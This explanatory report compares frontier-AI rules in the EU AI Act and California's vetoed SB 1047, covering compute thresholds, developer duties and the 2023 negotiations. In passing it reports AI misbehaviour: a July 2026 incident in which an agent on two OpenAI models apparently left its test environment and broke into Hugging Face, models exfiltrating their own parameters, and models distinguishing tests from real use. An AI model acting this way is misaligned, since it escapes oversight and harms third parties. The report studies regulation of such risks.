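# Frontier AI rules in the EU AI Act and in the United States after SB 1047

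## What were the two attempts to regulate the most capable AI models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A single model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, and other companies can build it into their own products. In 2023 and 2024, lawmakers in the European Union and California tried to put binding duties on the developers of these models, meaning the companies that train them. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) at the end of that month, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

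### Why lawmakers count computation

"Most capable of its time" is a poor legal test because the frontier moves with every major release, and a developer needs to know early whether the law will apply. The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, have this problem. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can integrate into many different systems. A stricter tier, the GPAI model with systemic risk, covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises whenever somebody trains a better model, and nobody can know in advance where it will be.

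Lawmakers therefore added a numerical threshold for training compute. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counted a newly trained model only if the computing power also cost more than $100 million at market rates.

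A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, and both thresholds refer to the total number of steps in training, not the speed of the machine. The two are easy to confuse, and even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, defines FLOPs as operations per second. SB 1047 used both measures because it also regulated owners of large computing clusters, which it defined by a speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that maximum speed, running nonstop at full speed, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations and a little over one day to pass the European threshold. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

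The EU AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its binding articles, give the reasons for using training computation to identify the most capable models. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page treats computation as one of several approximations of capability and concedes that the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after it reaches the market. The next recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, adds that developers plan and allocate computing power before training, so they can tell in advance that a model will cross the threshold. They must then notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models, within two weeks. A capability test could not provide such early notice because it can be run only once the model exists.

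Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that smaller, specialised models may prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security. Later technical developments partly support him. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. The EU's compute count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data but stops at deployment, so it leaves out the computation a model uses to answer its users. The same report found that larger training runs still produce better models, so training compute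 remains a usable proxy, though a looser one than when lawmakers chose it.

The objection applies more strongly to the Californian bill than to the European law. The Commission can amend the European threshold without a new act of Parliament, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing figure from 2027, but the $100 million floor on training cost would have stayed in the statute, adjusted only for inflation. A dangerous model trained from scratch for less than that would have remained outside the bill whatever the agency did. Still, Newsom preferred to assess a system's actual risks regardless of its size, which leaves open who must make the assessment and when. A threshold settles both, though crudely. The European threshold was still 10^25 in the Act's text as consolidated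 on 27 July 2026.

### The harms in view

Both texts grew out of worry about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. SB 1047 turned these worries into a legal list of "critical harms". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The third, which corresponds to loss of control, was harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill also covered other harms of comparable gravity, but it exempted harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

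European law covers a wider range of risks. The European Commission's guidance to developers gives two examples of "systemic risk": a lower barrier to building chemical or biological weapons, and unintended problems in controlling autonomous models. But the statutory definition also includes negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". CSIS points out that this covers societal dangers such as large-scale manipulation, which the American bills do not address. A model could therefore pose a systemic risk under the EU AI Act without threatening a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it.

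The evidence for these dangers varies in strength. For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses in which AI companies reported that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in their operations. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That is a weaker finding than showing that the models would help. A reassuring test result is also weak evidence, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

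Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that safety protocols "must be adopted". But he did not think SB 1047 was grounded well enough in evidence, and he wanted a law that was.

### A product law for a continent, a bill for one state

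The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law because of limits on what the EU may legislate about. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the EU has only the powers its member states have conferred on it by treaty. One of the broadest is the power to regulate the single market, in which goods and services circulate among 27 countries. So the EU approached AI much as it approaches other products, sorting AI systems into tiers of risk, banning a few practices outright and setting conditions for selling the riskier systems. Rules for GPAI models were added later in the drafting and, as Kaminski and Selbst observe, fit this scheme badly. Product regulators assess whether a product is safe for its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

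As in product law, a developer falls under the GPAI rules by "placing on the market" a model, which means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or for free. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that a developer generally also does this when it builds the model into its own service. Because the Act is a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state, without the need for matching national laws.

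The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on the December 2023 deal, says that developers of upper-tier models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These are compliance duties, so a regulator can punish a breach even if no one is harmed. The AI Act gives injured individuals no right of redress.

Unlike the EU AI Act, SB 1047 was a state bill, written by California state senator Scott Wiener when the United States had no federal statute on frontier models. It would have imposed requirements on developers before they began training a model, forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that the bill's backers argued somebody had to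 act while Congress stalled and the EU took the lead.

SB 1047 would have mattered far beyond California because, by Newsom's count, the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He accepted that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" so long as Congress did nothing. After the veto, the Office of Senator Wiener complained that the companies faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only unenforceable voluntary commitments. In June 2026 there was still no federal framework, and President Trump's administration was pressing for one that would override, or "preempt", state AI laws it considered burdensome.

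The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2023 | EU | Parliament and Council announce political agreement on the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | California | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| July 2025 | EU | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance |
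| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for developers of GPAI models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53, a lighter bill by the same author as SB 1047 |
| December 2025 | New York | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI models begin |

These dates suggest that Europe's success and America's failure were both only partial. In the EU, European and foreign developers had legal duties for a full year before the Commission could enforce them. California enacted a frontier AI statute, SB 53, twelve months after the veto. CSIS describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act as much lighter than SB 1047. Both centre on a safety framework, a document in which the developer sets out the severe risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts and what it then does. Many leading companies already had such documents.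 In CSIS's reading, the heavier American proposals failed and only those that mirrored industry practice became law.

### What counts as holding back a release

A law on frontier models can generate a lot of paperwork without changing which models reach the public. This report uses "deployment restraint" for cases where a rule or an official's act prevents, delays, narrows or reverses a model's release. Narrowing includes releasing the model to fewer people, in fewer countries or with some functions removed. Reversal means withdrawing a model that has already been released.

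A change to a release counts as deployment restraint only if a rule or an official caused it. A company may also postpone a model because its own tests alarmed its staff, because the product was not ready, or because it feared for its reputation. Such delays can make the public safer, but they are not deployment restraint. Neither are the extra safeguards that companies adopted in 2025, which Bengio and colleagues present as the companies' own choices at a time when most risk management was voluntary. The useful test is whether the developer would have released the same model, on the same date and to the same people, if the rule or the official had not existed.

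Two events from 2026 fall on different sides of this line. In April the American developer Anthropic gave only restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS's chronology, the White House began to consider a government review of such models only after that release, so the restriction looks like the company's own decision. On 12 June the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another model, Fable. The directive clearly restrained deployment, but neither the AI Act nor a state frontier AI law played any part in it.

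Some cases fall in between and are harder to judge. For example, a law might require a developer to publish a safety framework, and the developer might later delay a model because its framework requires more tests. The company made the decision, but the law may have discouraged it from deciding otherwise. Deciding whether such a delay counts requires evidence of what the company would have done without the law, which companies rarely publish.

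Three differences may explain why the AI Act became law and SB 1047 did not. First, most frontier developers are American, so European lawmakers were mainly regulating foreign companies, while Newsom was deciding on rules for companies in his own state. Second, SB 1047 threatened developers with liability, meaning they could have to answer in court for harm or for failing to take reasonable care to prevent it, whereas the AI Act relied on compliance duties. Third, Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission agreed on the Act's text in a closed negotiation called a trilogue, whereas a single governor could veto SB 1047. Each explanation implies something different about the laws that came afterwards.

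The other question is whether either approach has restrained the deployment of any model, since a law may pass without changing any developer's release decisions.

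## What does the EU AI Act require of developers of models with systemic risk?

The AI Act's rules for the most capable models are in Articles 51 to 55. Article 51 determines which GPAI models count as posing systemic risk, and Article 52 sets the procedure. Articles 53 and 54 contain duties for GPAI developers in general, and Article 55 adds four more for developers of models with systemic risk. Much of the wording is imprecise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) clarify some of it, and they carry weight because the Commission alone enforces these rules and will follow its own interpretation. But the guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

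### How a model enters the upper tier

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold for the systemic-risk tier is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. In 2024 the Commission estimated that training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

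According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of the moment "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition matters more in practice because the Commission expects companies to estimate their total compute before a large training run starts and to notify if it exceeds 10^25. The deadline can therefore expire before training has begun. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, because later training can push the same model over it.

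A developer can use its notification to argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and asks for actual or forecast benchmark results. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of the developer's duty to mitigate it.

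Developers are mostly left with the argument that their model is not among the most advanced. This should get easier to argue as the frontier moves further beyond 10^25, and a middling model that crosses that threshold today already has a better case than it would have had in 2024. The duties apply from the time the model meets the condition for the upper tier, and filing the argument does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it notifies the developer, but they can return if the facts change.

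A capable model can also fall below the compute threshold. In distillation, for example, a smaller model learns from a large "parent" model, and the Commission's counting rules leave out the computation used to train the parent. The smaller model may inherit much of the parent's ability and still stay below 10^25. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and first met before enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

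Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria for designation. The recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The recital calls for an overall assessment, so designation requires judgement, unlike the presumption, which depends on a calculation. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model if the developer failed to notify it as required.

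The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the classification rules. The Commission has been preparing to revisit them. Its research arm published six studies on subjects including compute thresholds and the use of a model's reach as a criterion, as MLex reported in *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 then made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. That order is a little odd, since the criteria exist to catch the models that the threshold misses.

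Outsiders may find it hard to tell which models are classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list, subject to trade secret protection, but sets no deadline for first publishing it.

### The duties and their gaps

Every developer of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements unless their model poses systemic risk.

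artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four further duties. The first requires the developer to evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous. The clause does not specify a test or a pass mark, or require an outside tester. The Commission conceded in 2025 that the field of external evaluators was still developing and that their methods might at first be inconsistent. The duty is hard to enforce while experts disagree about what counts as state of the art.

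Developers must also assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level", whether these come from developing the model, releasing it or using it. The Commission reads this as a continuous duty that begins with the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities, and lasts as long as the model does, with fuller reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions. Article 55 sets no limit on the risk that may remain after mitigation, and the Commission's standard of "effective, adequate, and proportionate" measures is also vague, so two companies could find the same danger, add quite different safeguards and both claim to comply.

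The developer must document "relevant information about serious incidents" and report it to the AI Office "without undue delay". The clause sets no specific deadline, and the Act does not define a serious incident for models. It does define one for AI systems, the finished products that contain models, and that definition covers events such as deaths and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission applies that definition to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control. Parameters are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer's permission.

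The remaining duty is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate level of cybersecurity". The Act does not specify which attackers the protection must be adequate against, though a lone criminal and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defences, at very different cost.

Developers can fill these gaps by following the voluntary Code of Practice until European technical standards replace it, or by persuading the Commission that they comply in some other way. The vagueness is useful because lawmakers did not have to write the testing methods of 2024 into the statute. But Article 55 alone lists the subjects developers must work on and barely specifies the results they must reach.

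### Release in Europe is the trigger

These duties apply to a developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer can do this by offering the model through a website chatbot, a phone app, a cloud service, a free download or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

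A model can also enter the EU market as part of another company's product. Suppose an American developer supplies its model to another American company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The Commission then regards the developer as having placed the model on the EU market, unless the developer had clearly excluded distribution and use there. In that case, the app's seller takes on the developer's duties.

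The Act is less clear about which duties apply before release. Its definition of a GPAI model excludes models that developers use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. The professional association IAPP, in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, concludes that the Act regulates only models that reach the EU market. Taken literally, the exclusion would postpone every duty until release, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify before training ends.

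The Commission treats a model as the same model from pre-training onwards. A company that trains a model with a view to releasing it must therefore notify the Commission, assess risks and protect the model during development. On this view, the exclusion in the definition covers only experiments and prototypes that never go on sale. This is a sensible way to reconcile the provisions, and Article 55 supports it by mentioning risks that stem from development. But the definition does not explicitly distinguish models intended for release from other models, and a developer facing a fine for something it did during training could ask the Court to apply the exclusion as written.

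The duties can apply to a model that a company uses only in-house. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Recital 97 exempts other internal uses, but the Commission explained in 2024 that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. On a broad reading, the duties therefore apply to every model with systemic risk, even if no one outside the company ever uses it.

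The narrow reading starts from the binding articles, which apply the duties to "providers". A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and that requires supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market". A recital can help explain those words but cannot replace them. The narrow reading looks stronger when a company in California uses a model only to help its researchers build a successor, because nobody in Europe has received anything and the resulting product may be a year away. It looks weaker when a model runs behind the scenes in a service with European customers, because the company is then using the model to supply the EU market.

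An incident in July 2026 showed why the boundary matters. An agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The models had left their test environment, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

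His complaint does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. A duty to report would depend on whether the models were on the EU market or being prepared for release there, and on whether a break-in by a model counts as a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines mention cyberattacks when describing breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". That phrase may cover an attack by a model on another company's computers, though that is not its most obvious meaning.

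### No permission needed

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission about its model, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply. The Act requires no licence to train a frontier model and no approval to release one. High-impact capabilities bring extra duties, but the Act sets no level of capability above which a model is banned. Article 55 does not require developers to build in a means of shutting a model down. Soares reported in July 2026 that American lawmakers were proposing such a "kill switch".

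Article 55 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The duty to mitigate may imply one, because if a developer finds a grave danger and no safeguard works, withholding the model may be the only way to comply. That argument is plausible in an extreme case but harder to make in milder ones, because the law sets no limit on how much risk may remain after mitigation.

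A developer may release a model without waiting for the European Commission's approval. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promised to collaborate closely with developers during the first year of the duties, particularly with companies that follow the Code, so that their models could reach the EU market "without delay". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model, but officials must decide to use that power.

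### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a Californian company plans to train a model for release in Europe and the United States. It has 20,000 chips, each with a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations per second, and expects to achieve 40 per cent of that peak. The European Commission's formula for training compute multiplies the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. The cluster would therefore perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and take about 43 days to reach 3 × 10^25 operations.

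If the company generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts towards the total. Computation for safety tests does not count, nor does computation for exploratory experiments that only teach the staff something. The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent in the estimate, so the true figure could be as low as 2.1 × 10^25. The presumption would still apply, because that is more than double the threshold.

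The run will pass 10^25 FLOP on the fifteenth day of training, but the company cannot wait until then to notify the Commission, because it already knows from its plan that the model will exceed the threshold. Within two weeks of knowing this, it must report its estimate of 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and describe how it calculated the figure. It may also argue that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, which weakens the company's argument, and the model's forecast benchmark scores, which may strengthen it if rivals are training with far more compute. Until the Commission accepts the argument, the company must meet all the obligations for models with systemic risk.

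The Commission interprets the Act as requiring the company to assess risks and secure the model from the first day of pre-training. Before release, the company must also appoint its representative in the EU, complete its documentation and run its evaluations. If adversarial testers find that the model gives real help to somebody planning a chemical attack, the company must document the result and mitigate the risk, for example by filtering the answers, retraining the model, restricting access or postponing the launch. Article 55 lets the company choose the measure and make the first judgement on whether a filter is good enough.

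The company then releases the model when it chooses. Article 55 does not require it to submit the test results first, although the AI Office says it expects developers of these models to report proactively. After release, the company must keep assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. If it later trains the model further, the Commission will treat the result as the same model, subject to the same duties.

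If another company does the further training, the Commission treats it as the developer of the modified model when it uses more than a third of the original compute, which in this example means more than 10^25 FLOP. That company would then have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for its own version. A company that fine-tunes the model with less compute would normally have none of these duties.

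## How did these duties survive the EU negotiations of 2023?

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had risk tiers only for particular uses of AI, and none for general-purpose models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the proposal came before ChatGPT.

The member states were the first to try to fill the gap. In the Council, where their governments negotiate, the presidency rotates every six months. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reports that the French presidency proposed some duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk uses, and that the Czech presidency then proposed applying the full set of high-risk duties to it. So in 2022 France was helping to extend the Act to general-purpose AI, which it tried to shield a year later.

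In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were steering the Act through the European Parliament, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Parliament settled on a separate category, "foundation models", which roughly corresponds to the GPAI models of the final Act. Parliament adopted its amendments in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

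The European Parliament's new Article 28b would have applied to foundation models regardless of their risk category. Developers would have had to show the authorities the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to run a quality management system, register each model in an EU database and design models so that their energy use could be measured. Developers of generative models would have had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The article had no stricter tier for the most capable models, an idea that came up in the autumn.

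### What the American developers asked for

OpenAI had started lobbying before ChatGPT existed. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that the Commission released under freedom-of-information rules. They record a June 2022 meeting where OpenAI staff worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, the company sent officials a white paper asking them to scrap an amendment that could have put systems like ChatGPT in that class.

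Parliament's text of June 2023 did not contain the amendment, and OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the separate category for foundation models. Perrigo counts this as a lobbying success. The documents show that OpenAI asked for the change before it was made, but Google and Microsoft were asking for much the same thing and Voss had his own objections, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's request mattered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he soon withdrew the threat.

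The best evidence for the later stages is in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its verdicts need some caution, but it obtained the companies' position papers from the Swedish government and published them. Microsoft wanted lawmakers to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. In August, the American government suggested that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

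The companies disagreed on some points and did not get everything they wanted. In October, when negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable" models, Microsoft argued that the Act should cover only the most capable models. A few days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier altogether. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the disclosure of copyrighted training material, but the final Act requires a summary of training content from every GPAI developer. Microsoft did better on independent experts, since the Act does not require an outside tester.

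These companies certainly had access to senior Commission officials. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that these officials held in 2023, up to the autumn, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Its later count put the corporate share at 78 per cent (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). These figures measure access, which is easier to establish than whether the meetings changed officials' minds.

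### The revolt of the three largest economies

In the autumn of 2023 Spain held the Council presidency and negotiated on the Council's behalf. It proposed a graduated approach with stricter rules for the most powerful models. The ideas under discussion for the top tier included regular external vetting and independent audits. The Future Society, a research group, estimated that about ten developers would fall into that tier.

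France and Germany then objected to the rules for models, and Parliament's negotiators ended a meeting early in protest. On 18 November the two countries and Italy set out their position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, so the Act should regulate applications. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

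The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and its limits. It might include the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and adversarial testing. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could consider a system of penalties only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules over an observation period and failed to correct themselves, and only after a further impact assessment.

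The three governments also opposed a two-tier approach, even though a tier for the largest models would have applied mainly to American companies and spared European ones. According to The Decoder, they objected to an earlier plan for a code that would bind only the major, mostly American developers, because customers might trust smaller European companies less if those companies had not made the same commitments. The governments therefore wanted light rules for everyone.

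Press accounts differed on how the paper would affect the talks. Reuters, in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), expected it to speed them up, presumably because three large countries had agreed on a common position. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a U-turn that made a graduated compromise less likely, and Fortune (2023) wrote that the three countries had thrown the Act into disarray. The next round of talks supported the more pessimistic accounts.

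### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

The governments had in mind Mistral, a French start-up with about twenty employees, and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha. Mistral was only a few months old, but its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was unusually well connected. O wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models from emerging. He also helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. As minister in 2022, he had called for more regulation of AI.

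Mistral and Aleph Alpha both had access to the top of government. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that President Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Elysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and the highest level of the state had made an announcement based on it the next. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha argued for regulating applications of AI but not the models themselves.

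The same argument appears in the joint paper. This overlap and the meetings strongly suggest that the start-ups influenced their governments, but they do not show that the idea came from the start-ups. Microsoft had told the Commission in March 2023 to regulate applications rather than the technology, and OpenAI had made the same case in 2022. The governments also had their own reasons. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

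European and American lobbying became even harder to tell apart in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. According to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, Mistral had been negotiating the deal while it lobbied to soften the law. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The request was reasonable given the overlap, but the timing does not prove that Microsoft directed the campaign.

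### The December bargain

On 27 November the two sides met again and made no progress. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that the Spanish presidency did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Parliament's negotiators countered that they could accept a code if some basic duties accompanied it and if models with systemic risk faced binding rules on evaluation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact. They also suggested criteria that officials could update as the technology changed, and proposed excluding models in fundamental research.

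The final round began on the afternoon of 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules for models in a first session of 22 hours and left law enforcement and national security for a second. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, put the total at 37 hours. In *The European AI Act is here!*, Breton (2023) described the deal as imposing transparency requirements on every general-purpose model and stronger requirements on powerful models with systemic impact.

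The outcome was close to Parliament's offer of 27 November. IAPP reported that the main duties for the upper tier became binding law in broad terms, while codes of practice, drafted with help from industry, civil society and scientists, would supply the detail. The three governments therefore got a code, but it is subordinate to the legal duties and does not replace them. The environmental part of the offer is missing from Article 55 as adopted, although the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act* still listed environmental standards for systemic models after the December agreement.

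The table compares Parliament's text and the three governments' paper with the final law.

| Matter | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models, in a single tier | All GPAI models, with a stricter tier presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Legal form | Binding duties | Code of conduct, no sanctions at first | Binding duties, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |
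| Risk assessment | Every foundation model | Model card reporting test results | Upper tier only; **dropped** for other models |
| Independent experts | Mentioned in the text | A public body could check model cards | **Dropped** as a requirement |
| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material | No specific duty | Summary of all training content, plus a copyright policy |
| Quality management, registration by the developer, design for measuring energy use, safeguards against illegal output | Required, the last for generative models only | No specific duty | **Dropped** as separate duties |

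Both sides could claim to have won. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, which is right if the deal is compared with the joint paper. Corporate Europe Observatory saw a major victory for the large technology companies and complained that negotiators had deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations. That is fair compared with the June text, at least for models below the threshold, but it understates the remaining duties of upper-tier developers to assess and reduce risks.

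The threshold determined which companies faced the stricter duties. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model above it, although the Commission spoke that year of a handful of companies developing models at that scale. Both figures are below The Future Society's estimate of ten, which was based on a looser description of the top tier. If only GPT-4 qualified, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had escaped the stricter duties for the time being. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's director, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder said the current version was fine.

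### How close the duties came to removal

Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss in Parliament, gave the most pessimistic account. He told IAPP that when Parliament's team walked out in November, he would have given the Act a "0% or 10% chance" of passing. A few days later he put the chance of it being ready before the 2024 European elections at 50-50. Both estimates were for the whole Act, and he gave them before the three governments had circulated their paper. Tudorache called the rules for models the "most difficult" issue but remained optimistic.

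Parliament's side had an incentive to sound alarmed, since public worry put pressure on the three governments, but others described the same danger. According to PYMNTS, six people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that the impasse threatened the legislation. The schedule added to the risk. Without a deal in December, the law would have slipped into 2024, and The Next Web's *Inside the EU’s tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023) warned that it might not pass until after the June elections.

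The Council presidency's position on 27 November is better evidence about the duties themselves. Nine days before the final round, the presidency was offering nothing firmer than codes of conduct. Benifei had acknowledged on 15 November that taking the rules out of the text and leaving them to later measures might unblock the talks, though he did not want that. If Parliament had given way, the binding duties would have been dropped.

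There is little sign that Parliament was about to give up these duties. The journalist Bertuzzi (2024) described Parliament as united in wanting hard rules, because it thought it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the burden on smaller companies. The whole Act therefore seems to have been more likely to collapse or face a long delay than to pass without these duties. The talks were closed, so it is hard to know what moved the Council in those nine days.

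Bertuzzi reports that even after the December agreement, France tried to delay the vote of the member states' ambassadors and sought allies to win concessions or reject the deal. By then negotiators had finalized the operative articles, and Belgium, which had taken over the presidency in January, told governments to accept or reject the text as it stood. Germany agreed to support it in the last week before the vote, after its digital minister, Volker Wissing, became isolated within his own coalition. Italy, which held the presidency of the G7 and had no leading AI start-up to defend, chose not to oppose the text. The ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February 2024. France attached conditions to its support, including that the EU reassess the threshold and the criteria for the upper tier.

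## What would SB 1047 have required, and how did it fail?

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, five days after the ambassadors of the EU's member states approved the AI Act. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a record of the bill's passage, lists ten rounds of amendments, and some descriptions of the bill mix up the versions. The version that matters is the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed and sent to the governor.

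### The models and harms it covered

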